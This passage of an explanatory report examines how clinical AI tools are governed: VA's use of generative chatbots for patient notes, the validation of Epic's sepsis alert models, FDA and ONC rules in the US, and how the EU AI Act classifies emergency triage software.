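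Federal policy also pushed VA toward speed. OMB told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that hold back innovation. A VA AI leader described the guidance to the inspectors as an instruction to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Charles Worthington, a VA technology official, told colleagues in an email published by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, that the memorandum kept many of the old requirements in slimmer form. His summary was to continue what VA was doing, "but go faster". VA's strategy, *Building the Future* (2025), follows the same approach. VA planned to "rapidly expand" access to general-purpose "internal" AI tools, but to pilot scribes and expand them only if they worked.

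VA also had few people responsible for safe use. According to the VA OIG memorandum, VHA's National AI Institute had three staff and worked only informally with the chief AI officer's team. Neither group consulted the National Center for Patient Safety when VA introduced the chatbots.

VA OIG calls the comparison between chatbots and search engines flawed. A search engine finds links to websites, whereas a chatbot turns what the user supplies into new text, such as an entry in a patient's record. A doctor who reads a web page still writes the note herself, but a chatbot's sentence can go into the record under her name, and the next doctor will take it as something she observed.

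The inspectors accept that VA's wish to cut bureaucracy was consistent with the memorandum, but note that the memorandum also requires precautions in proportion to the risk. VA also reads the delegation rule more broadly than its text supports. OMB wants "trained and accountable agency officials at the lowest appropriate level" to assess and accept the risks of a use. An official who examines the evidence and accepts a risk for a whole hospital does a different job from a clinician who checks her own draft at the end of a shift and is prone to automation bias.

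The report mainly criticizes the leaders who gave clinicians the generative AI tools, although the headline of FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* attributes the haste to the clinicians.

### Is a drafted note "a principal basis" for a decision?

VA's strongest legal argument rests on an OMB footnote, though the inspectors don't report VA making it. The footnote accepts that AI can be part of a medical decision process without being high-impact, if its output isn't actually a principal basis for the decision. When a doctor examines a patient, chooses a treatment and then has a chatbot write up the visit, she has made the decision before the draft exists.

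The argument is weaker for other readers and other uses. The memorandum requires "a" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one. OMB also says a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so VA can't settle the question by saying that clinicians always decide.

| Use of the chatbot | Who relies on the text | A principal basis? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor drafts the note of a visit she conducted | The doctor, who remembers the visit | Probably not, for that day's decisions |
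| Psychiatrist reads that note three months later | Someone who wasn't there | Often, if the note is the only account |
| Doctor reads a chatbot's summary in place of the full record, then prescribes | Someone who hasn't seen the original | Very likely |

The argument about the doctor's own note also applies to the scribe, because a doctor who uses it has been in the room and made her decision. VA could defend treating the tools differently on other grounds. For example, the scribe processes private conversations, and privacy is one of the interests in OMB's definition. But if VA's concern is wrong notes, it should treat both tools the same way.

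VA OIG discloses in an appendix that its team used Copilot Chat, one of the two chatbots under review, to go through interview transcripts, documents and questionnaire responses for its own report. It decided that this use was not high-impact because its inspectors do not use AI as the principal basis for decisions or actions. In November 2025, its *Artificial Intelligence Reporting* web page listed no high-impact determinations or waivers.

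The conclusion resembles VA's claim that its staff always make the decisions, as a VA official could fairly point out. But the inspectors had better support for their conclusion. They used standardized prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, compared the output with the source material, edited the text and took responsibility for it. VA also saw a draft and could object before publication, whereas a patient rarely gets to correct a note before another doctor relies on it. A mistake in the report would be embarrassing but unlikely to injure anyone.

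The inspectors' check also had a weakness, because omissions are harder to catch than false statements. If Copilot Chat had skipped a passage in which a VA leader described a safeguard, they might not have noticed.

The inspectors' use and the doctor's summary involve the same product, but only the summary is a strong candidate for the high-impact label. OMB applies its rules to "use cases", so VA didn't have to give all of Copilot Chat one label. It could have listed clinical notes and summaries as high-impact uses, but not meeting minutes and emails.

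### The recommendations and VA's plans

VA agreed to act on all three recommendations and set April 2027 as the target for each.

| What VA OIG recommended | VA's answer | What VA plans |
|---|---|---|
| Review current use, define which clinical uses are permissible, and set out oversight and ways to reduce risk | Agreed in principle | Guidance on clinical use, technical controls to enforce it, and penalties for inappropriate use |
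| Evaluate whether safeguards for high-impact tools such as the scribe should be adapted for the chatbots | Agreed | Testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring, training and "transparency mechanisms" |
| Add AI risks to existing patient safety programs and train staff to report them | Agreed | Education, and changes to the reporting system to track AI incidents |

The second recommendation is milder than the report's criticism, since it calls for VA to consider adapting the safeguards but not to apply the label. VA's plan would cover the first four of the seven safeguards, but it doesn't mention appeals or public feedback, and it deals with human oversight only as part of "staff responsibilities". Most of the practical benefit could come from those four. But if VA adopts them without the label, OMB's rule that agencies must stop non-compliant uses won't apply to the chatbots.

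The penalties could work against the third recommendation. A doctor who faces discipline for using a chatbot wrongly has a reason not to mention it when a patient is harmed. To get honest reports, VA will need something like the voluntary, blinded reporting in the Joint Commission's guidance.

VA made some changes before the final report. After the January warning, it gave the National Center for Patient Safety a seat on a committee that assesses AI. In 2025, the center had asked for an AI category in the reporting system that VA shares with the Defense Department, but had received no formal decision. It now plans to add one in an upcoming update. The category will help only when the person filing the report knows that AI wrote the note, so it can't replace a tag in the record. The "transparency mechanisms" in VA's plan might include tags, but VA doesn't say so.

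Neither report recommended suspending the chatbots, and VA didn't offer to. Its plan allows clinical use to continue for up to ten months after the June report while officials write the rules. The tools are changing in the meantime. VA told the inspectors that Copilot Chat can now search the web, which it couldn't do during the review, so a draft note could include material from outside the patient's record. VA also plans to add a clinical AI agent to its new electronic record system to reduce the time clinicians spend on documentation, according to Nextgov's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026).

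## Sepsis alerts and the US test for medical-device software

Unlike a chatbot that a VA doctor chooses to open, a sepsis alert runs on every patient in the hospital and interrupts staff when a patient's score gets too high. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It accounts for an estimated 1.7 million adult hospitalizations a year in the US, and mortality rises by about 4% with each hour's delay in treatment, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

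In a hypothetical case, a 68-year-old woman is recovering from a hip operation. Every 15 minutes, software recalculates her risk of sepsis from her vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and medicines. At 2 a.m. her score passes the hospital's threshold and a message appears on a nurse's screen. The nurse examines her and calls the doctor on duty, who orders blood cultures and starts antibiotics.

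This use is decision-relevant, even though the vendor can fairly call it "support" because the doctor chose the treatment. The doctor was covering 60 patients that night and went to this one because of the alert. The absence of an alert can also affect care, since a nurse who is used to the alerts may worry less about a feverish patient when none appears. If the alert is false, the patient may get antibiotics she doesn't need.

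### The first Epic model and the 2021 study

Epic Systems, whose electronic health record software many large US hospitals use, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model worked like a points system, in which each item in the record raised or lowered the score by an amount that was the same at every hospital.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They used a threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended.

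| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), so its sensitivity was 33%. It still flagged 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those involved sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Clinicians had already caught many of the cases the model found. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of all sepsis cases, who had not received antibiotics promptly.

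Epic objected that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals do before they start using the model. Tuning the threshold would have had limited benefit, because the model was poor at telling patients with sepsis from those without it. A common measure of that ability is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

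At other hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several evaluations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The problem extended beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five Epic models, including one that predicts missed appointments, and found lower and more variable AUCs than the company had reported.

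One suspected cause was that the first model counted antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics for a feverish patient usually suspects an infection already, so she learns little from a score that rises afterwards. But the rise makes the model look better in a test that counts every score until the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis.

### What version 2 improved

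Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and each hospital can train it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the first version. These are Epic's figures, as reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

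The researchers followed 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems, all of which had trained the model locally. Version 2 produced the live alerts while version 1 ran silently, so the study could compare them on the same patients. Version 2 did better at every site and threshold. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of each site's sepsis cases. The last column below is calculated from their published rates.

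| Health system | Threshold that catches 60% | AUC | Positive predictive value | Patients flagged per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | About 190 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | About 150 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | About 85 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | About 55 |

MetroHealth had the best AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. The model did worst at the two systems that contributed only specialist referral centers, where patients are sicker and more often develop sepsis after days in hospital. Such cases are harder to predict than infections that began outside the hospital. The researchers found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those expected from how common sepsis was in each group.

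The 60% also excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count by then. Epic advises against relying on a score from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. The excluded patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the alert caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis patients. The omission probably matters less than that figure suggests, since doctors may already have suspected sepsis in many of these patients.

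The table counts each patient once, however many times the score passed the threshold. Staff would see more alerts than the table shows, because the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and the median Michigan patient had 93 scores. When Wong and colleagues counted scores individually, only 3% to 5% of those above the threshold came within 12 hours before sepsis. Staff would have to respond to or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one.

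The model's performance may be slightly overstated, because the study's definition of sepsis depends partly on what doctors do. A patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore help a doubtful case meet the definition, which makes the alert look correct. This is the opposite of the earlier falls example, where acting on alerts made the model look worse. The researchers checked for this bias and found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch.

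Among the patients the model caught, the median warning came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before they met the definition. The study was not designed to test whether the warnings saved lives. A randomized trial at MetroHealth by Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) is more informative about this, although it tested an early warning system that used version 1. When emergency staff and a pharmacist saw the alerts, patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, versus 3.0 hours when they didn't. With about 600 patients, the trial was too small to show whether the alerts prevented deaths, but it suggests that a mediocre model can speed up treatment if someone is responsible for responding to its alerts.

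### The four criteria

The law that took administrative software out of the definition of a medical device in 2016 also took out some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. To qualify, a software function has to meet four criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
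2. It is intended to display, analyze or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support a health professional, or give them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

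A warning that a new prescription interacts with a medicine the patient already takes can meet all four criteria, since the doctor can read the evidence and decide whether it applies. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA says its device policies still cover software intended for patients or their caregivers.

The FDA published its interpretation of the criteria in 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that some companies and commentators, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, complained that the agency had added conditions arguably not in the law. Their complaint had a basis in the text, because the criteria don't mention risk scores or urgent decisions.

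The agency replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026. Three of its positions matter most for a sepsis alert:

- **Single recommendations.** In 2022 the FDA expected software to offer a list of options, so a program that named one treatment was a device. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. If only one antibiotic suits a patient's infection, the developer no longer has to pad the list with worse ones.
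- **Risk scores.** In 2022 the FDA counted a score for the risk of a specific disease as a reason to regulate the software. It now tolerates some scores, such as the estimate of future heart trouble that its officials use as an example.
- **Urgent decisions.** The FDA still regulates software for time-critical decisions because of the automation bias its officials warn about.

The first two depend largely on how the FDA enforces the law. Software that the agency chooses not to regulate can still legally be a device, and the agency could change its policy without new legislation.

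Law firms disagree about how much changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift, but its assessment also includes the relaxed guidance on wellness products and the withdrawal of a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of software. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the change is large for the maker of a heart-risk calculator but small for the maker of a sepsis alert.

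### A sepsis alert under the criteria

The table applies the criteria to an alert like the one for the woman with the hip operation.

| Criterion | Does the alert meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Arguable | Vital signs that a nurse enters are ordinary medical information, but a continuous feed from a bedside monitor would probably fail |
| 2. Medical information | Probably | The model uses data from the patient's record |
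| 3. Supports a professional | Probably, after the 2026 changes | A nurse or doctor receives the alert, though it is a risk score for one disease |
| 4. The professional can review the basis | No, on the FDA's reading | The decision is urgent, and a score from hundreds of small trees is hard to check at the bedside |

Software that fails even one criterion loses the exclusion, so the alert appears to be a device. The FDA's 2022 guidance gave a nearly identical example, software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis from a patient's data and alerts staff.

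A vendor could reply that the alert only asks a nurse to look at the patient, and that a warning several hours ahead leaves time to think. This argument is reasonable for a list that a team reviews each morning, but harder to make for a message at 2 a.m., because the main reason to buy the product is that an hour's delay can be dangerous. The more a vendor's marketing emphasizes urgency, the weaker its claim to the exclusion. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* (2026) likewise warns that claims of time-critical use can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight.

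The tolerance for single recommendations doesn't help much either. An alert telling the doctor to start antibiotics now would qualify only if no other choice were appropriate. For a feverish patient two days after surgery, the doctor might also reasonably take cultures, look for another cause or examine her again in an hour.

Epic's model nonetheless does not appear to have FDA authorization, and hundreds of hospitals use it. The FDA's guidance is advisory, and the agency does not seem to have taken public action against the company over the model. EU law, by contrast, lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use of AI.

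### A product that the FDA reviewed

In April 2024 the FDA authorized its first AI tool for sepsis, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis. The agency used its route for new types of device, which also sets the requirements for later products of the same type.

| | Epic's version 2 | Sepsis ImmunoScore |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults in the emergency department or hospital, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis | Patients whose doctors suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture |
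| Data | Information already in the record | Up to 22 measurements, including blood markers of infection and inflammation |
| Output | A score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, with a threshold that the hospital chooses | A score and one of four risk categories for sepsis within 24 hours |
| Outside review before sale | None apparent | FDA authorization |

The authorized product had an AUC of 0.81 in an external validation by Bhargava and colleagues (2024), slightly below Epic's lowest result in the four health systems. The comparison is unfair, however, because the authorized product has to separate sepsis from other illnesses among patients who already look infected, which is harder than finding sepsis patients in a whole hospital.

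The FDA's review adds a fixed intended use, evidence that an outsider has examined, and rules on which changes the company must submit for a new review. It does not prove that patients do better. It also doesn't give a hospital a substitute for Epic's alert, since nobody had ordered a blood culture for the woman who had the hip operation before her score rose.

Local training also complicates outside review. If 95 organizations each train version 2 on their own patients, they end up with different models, so the FDA would have to review the training method and its limits as well as any single model. The agency can approve a plan for future changes in advance, which might suit a product like this one, but each hospital would still have to test its own version.

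### What falls to the hospital

Someone has to choose the alert threshold, which means deciding how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer cases. At Michigan's rates, a hospital with 20,000 patients a year would flag about 3,800 of them at the 60% threshold. About 490 of those would have sepsis, and the alert would miss another 330 cases. If a nurse spent ten minutes on each flagged patient, the checks would take about 630 hours a year, even if the alert fired only once per patient. *Transforming sepsis management* advises measuring sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold staff will actually use, because a hospital can't predict its workload from AUC alone.

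A hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. Michigan needed a threshold as low as 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have missed many more of them there.

A short silent run gives only a rough estimate of the alert's sensitivity. If a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month and 41 of them develop sepsis, a sensitivity estimate of 60% from one month's data could be off by 15 percentage points in either direction. After six months, the margin falls to about six points.

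Wong and colleagues would ideally have tested both versions of the alert silently, but the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care and couldn't switch them off. A hospital that already has an alert can keep it on while the new version runs silently. This is safer for patients, but the old alert will influence who gets cultures and antibiotics, and therefore who counts as a sepsis case.

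**Alert burden.** Many hospitals would silence repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, this greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. Silencing can also delay a needed alert. If an alert fires at 8 p.m., a nurse finds nothing wrong, and the patient deteriorates at midnight, the software would not alert again until 4 a.m. The hospital could let the alert fire again if the score rises sharply, or have a nurse reassess flagged patients at each change of shift.

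The move to version 2 shows why models need checks after updates. Both versions use a scale from 0 to 100, but their scores don't mean the same thing. A hospital that switched models and kept the old threshold of 6 would probably have had far too many alerts, because version 2 flagged nearly a fifth of Michigan's patients even at a threshold of 14.

A model's performance can also change while its software stays the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert in April 2020, after the first Covid-19 patients arrived. The pandemic had changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was raising false alerts. The hospital could act quickly because it had a committee with the authority to withdraw the tool.

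### The federal rule on information about predictive tools

Hospitals have had some help with this work from another part of the government, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare program that affects what they are paid, so the companies that make it have a strong reason to meet ONC's requirements.

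From January 2025, a company whose certified software offered a predictive tool had to manage the tool's risks and give users 31 "source attributes". These worked like a label, covering who developed and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer had validated it, and the plan for maintaining and monitoring it. ONC applied these requirements whether or not the FDA regarded the tool as a device, so they covered sepsis alerts. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) sets out these requirements and others, such as letting selected staff choose which tools are active.

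In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the label (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The whole proposal drew more than 6,400 comments, and the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

ONC went ahead and published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. The duties to provide source attributes and manage risks end on 28 December, though companies may keep publishing the information. ONC was more cautious elsewhere, removing 14 of its 60 certification criteria after proposing to remove 34 (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, 2026).

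Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination already covered the safety of algorithms. Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the labels at the bedside, but argues that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and approve software. These staff needed the labels before launch, and could later compare the vendor's promises with the tool's results.

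That argument is persuasive for sepsis alerts. A night nurse has no use for a description of training data, but a committee could have used it to learn that a model counted antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, and then asked how the model performed without them. However, developers wrote the label themselves, and Michigan could not have predicted its AUC of 0.63 from a label listing Epic's reported 0.76 to 0.83.

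### Less needless regulation, or less outside checking

Supporters of the 2026 changes can point to real waste. Doctors used heart-risk scores on paper long before anyone put them in software, and regulating such a score as a device adds cost but little safety. The health department estimates that HTI-5 will save about $1.55 billion. Developers could spend the time saved on products that hospitals want, and ONC expects more competition to give hospitals more choice.

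But hospitals may not see much of the savings. ONC's analysis assumes that developers will invest their savings in innovation and not directly cut their customers' costs, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Hospitals and clinicians told ONC that the change would leave them with the burden of vetting AI. A developer can write one description of its training data for all its customers. If hundreds of hospitals each have to ask for that description, or run tests to make up for not having it, they will probably spend more in total than the developer would.

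Nonalgorithmic's evidence for outside checking comes from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps review treatment requests in six states. In its first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently wrong denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Medicare was checking its own contractors, so the case is weak evidence on whether labels work, but it shows that a regulator with access to the records can find errors that patients and doctors couldn't have counted.

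ONC justified removing the label partly by saying that the FDA is responsible for the safety of algorithms. In the same year, the FDA expanded the set of algorithms for which it does not enforce its requirements, so a hospital may now have neither an FDA review nor a label for a heart-risk calculator.

The problem with sepsis alerts predates the January 2026 guidance. Under the FDA's interpretation, they were already devices and still are, yet the most widely used one reached hundreds of hospitals without a public review. Loosening the guidance didn't cause that, and restoring the 2022 version wouldn't fix it. The FDA would have to enforce its position or say openly that it will leave these alerts to hospitals. The label was the only federal requirement that reached these alerts in practice, so its removal is the more serious loss for hospitals that use them.

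ONC may return to AI oversight in its next proposal, HTI-6, which could appear before the end of 2026, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). It is unclear whether HTI-6 would include new transparency requirements. In the meantime, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every model update. A large university hospital can probably get its vendor to agree. A rural hospital with one IT manager has less bargaining power and fewer people to read the answers, and is less likely to have the staff to test the alert itself.

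## Emergency triage under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates emergency triage software more strictly than US rules regulate sepsis alerts. It lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the makers of triage software will have to test, document and register it before selling it. Hospitals that use the software will also have duties.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules and changed some of them. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current text. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that buys a triage tool is a deployer.

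Suppose a 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with a letter from his family doctor. A clerk fills in a form. A nurse reads the letter, examines him and gives him an urgency level from 1 (see immediately) to 5 (can wait). The hospital has one AI tool that checks that the form is complete, another that summarizes the letter, and a third that proposes the urgency level.

### Two routes to high-risk status

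Under the first route, in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Annex I includes the Medical Devices Regulation. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the EU's device laws require assessment by an outside body, called a notified body, for all but some of the lowest-risk devices. Triage software that counts as a medical device will therefore usually be high-risk.

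The Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, AI that decides when a heart monitor's alarm sounds would still qualify, but AI that dims the monitor's screen to save power presumably would not.

The second route, in Article 6(2), is a list of uses in Annex III. Point 5(d) covers AI that classifies emergency calls or sends out ambulances, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The point is badly worded. In the copy of the 2024 text on Springlex, it can be read as covering AI that sets priorities for dispatching triage systems, although triage systems are not dispatched. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) settle the practical question with an example in which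 AI that puts emergency-department patients in order of priority is high-risk, even if it makes no clinical assessment.

Annex III lists uses, so triage software can be high-risk in the EU without being a medical device. In the US, by contrast, the test for sepsis alerts is only whether the software is a device. Many triage tools will be high-risk under both Annex III and the EU's device route, and Osborne Clarke reads the Commission's draft as applying both. The draft is ambiguous, since one passage treats Annex III as a fallback for tools that the device route doesn't cover. The amended Article 43 supports the firm's reading, however, because it provides for systems that fall under both routes. Makers of such systems follow the assessment procedure in device law, which must then also cover the AI Act's requirements.

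If a triage tool is not a medical device, its provider assesses the tool's compliance without a notified body. Providers therefore have a reason to argue that their tools are not devices, even though the tools are high-risk either way. Device makers may be spared some duplicate work, because the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already protects people well enough to replace parts of the Act.

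### The four exemptions and the profiling exception

Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider has to show that at least one of four conditions applies:

1. **The system performs a narrow procedural task.** It may sort documents into fixed categories or find duplicates. According to the European Commission, a system that scores or ranks material, or labels it "useful" or "less useful", goes beyond this.
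2. **It improves the result of finished human work.** A tool could point out that a nurse's completed note mentions the left leg in one line and the right leg in another. It could not replace her level 4 with a level 2, because that would be a different result and not an improved one.
3. **It detects deviations from past decisions.** After the decisions are made, a tool could show that patients with stomach pain get lower urgency at weekends. It must not replace or influence the completed assessments without a proper human review.
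4. **It performs a preparatory task.** Indexing, searching and linking files are examples. The Commission accepts a general input to a person's assessment, such as references to the relevant rules, but not a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case.

The Commission wants authorities to interpret all four exemptions narrowly. They apply only to the Annex III route, so a triage tool that is high-risk as a medical device doesn't qualify for them.

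A system that profiles people can't use any of the exemptions. The Act borrows the term "profiling" from EU privacy law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, work performance or behavior. Sorting patients by age isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting which of them will get worse is. A tool that compares weekend and weekday decisions may qualify for the third exemption, but one that also rates individual nurses would be profiling them, much like the Commission's example of a system that evaluates recruiters.

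### The three tools

| Tool | On the Annex III list? | Possible exemption | Profiling? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that the form is complete | Arguably not | Narrow procedural task | No | Not high-risk |
| Summarizes the referral letter | Probably, if nurses use it to set urgency | Preparatory task | Only if it evaluates the patient's health | Disputed |
| Proposes an urgency level | Yes | None | Yes | High-risk |

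The form checker is the easiest case, because the Commission gives flagging incomplete forms as an example of a narrow procedural task. In that example, though, the form goes back to the applicant. If an emergency department kept patients out of the queue until their forms were complete, an unconscious patient with no identity card would wait longest, so the hospital has to make sure that a missing field never delays a nurse's assessment.

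The provider might also argue that checking forms isn't triage. The Commission considers software that schedules appointments or estimates healing times for bed planning to be outside the list, and a form checker looks similar. If this argument holds, the provider doesn't have to document and register its system, as it would if it claimed an exemption.

The urgency tool is high-risk even if a nurse confirms every level. In the Commission's view, human involvement can't change a system's purpose, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk label simply by adding a person. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The VA's argument that its clinicians always make the decisions would therefore not help here. The EU's draft rules for drug factories are more flexible, since they let a company test a model less when a person makes the decision.

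The Commission treats the two tools as a single high-risk system if the urgency tool uses the second tool's summaries and their joint output influences how soon the man sees a doctor. This applies even if the vendor sells the tools separately.

### Recording and registering an exemption

The provider assesses for itself whether an exemption applies, without advance approval from any authority, and must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market. Under the Commission's draft, this record should describe the system's intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which exemption applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile anyone. National authorities can request the record, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

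The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the registration requirement, which it describes as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. A provider that claims an exemption must still enter itself and its system in a public EU database, but with less information than before. A hospital can therefore check whether a summarizer's vendor has claimed an exemption and ask for the reasoning before buying. The law requires the vendor to give its file only to the authorities, so the hospital would do well to put the request in the contract.

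### What a hospital has to do

Article 26 sets out the duties of an organization that uses a high-risk system. The right-hand column applies them to the urgency tool.

| Duty | In the emergency department |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | If the instructions cover only adults, staff don't use the tool for children |
| Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it | A senior nurse can overrule the tool and have it switched off |
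| Make sure that input data are relevant and representative, where the hospital controls them | Staff enter the vital signs that the tool relies on |
| Keep the automatic logs for at least six months | The hospital can look up which level the tool proposed for each patient |
| Monitor the tool, and suspend it if it may endanger people | The hospital alerts the provider and the authority, and nurses go back to unaided triage |
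| Report serious incidents immediately | The provider hears first, then any importer or distributor, and the authority |
| Inform the people affected | Patients learn that the hospital uses AI, and staff and their representatives learn before launch |

Hospitals that are public bodies or provide public services must also assess how an Annex III system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it, and send the results to the authority. They can refer to an existing assessment under privacy law for any part it already covers.

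A serious incident includes a death or serious harm to health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. "Indirectly" matters in triage because the software never touches the patient. If the man with the letter has a heart attack after three hours in the waiting room, someone has to connect it to the level 4 that the tool proposed. Unlike the VA's untagged notes, the urgency tool's log makes this possible, provided someone checks it.

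The legal minimum of six months is a short time to keep a log. A family may complain a year after a death, and a hospital that keeps only the minimum will have deleted the log by then. Privacy law may limit how long the hospital can keep the data, so it should set the retention period before launch. The log also can't show what triage level the nurse would have chosen without the tool. To find out, the hospital could have nurses record their own level before they see the tool's, perhaps for one patient in 50.

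A hospital can also become a provider by accident. Under Article 25, an organization that changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including the assessment before use. An emergency department would do this by asking a general-purpose chatbot for urgency levels. The chatbot's maker would have to help with documentation and access unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Many makers will probably rule them out, and the hospital would then have to document a model it can't inspect.

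### When the rules apply

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. It isn't obvious which new date applies to a triage tool that falls under both routes, and a cautious maker would work to the earlier one. Device law already applies to any tool that counts as a device.

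Systems on the market before the high-risk rules apply don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor could therefore sell an urgency tool to a private hospital in November 2027 and stay outside the rules if it made no significant design changes. Under Article 111(2) of the Act, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. This deadline covers tools for public hospitals, at least where national law treats them as public authorities.

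The Act required the Commission to publish its guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but the draft didn't come out until 19 May, and the consultation ran until 23 July. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. The guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

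### Is a summary only preparatory?

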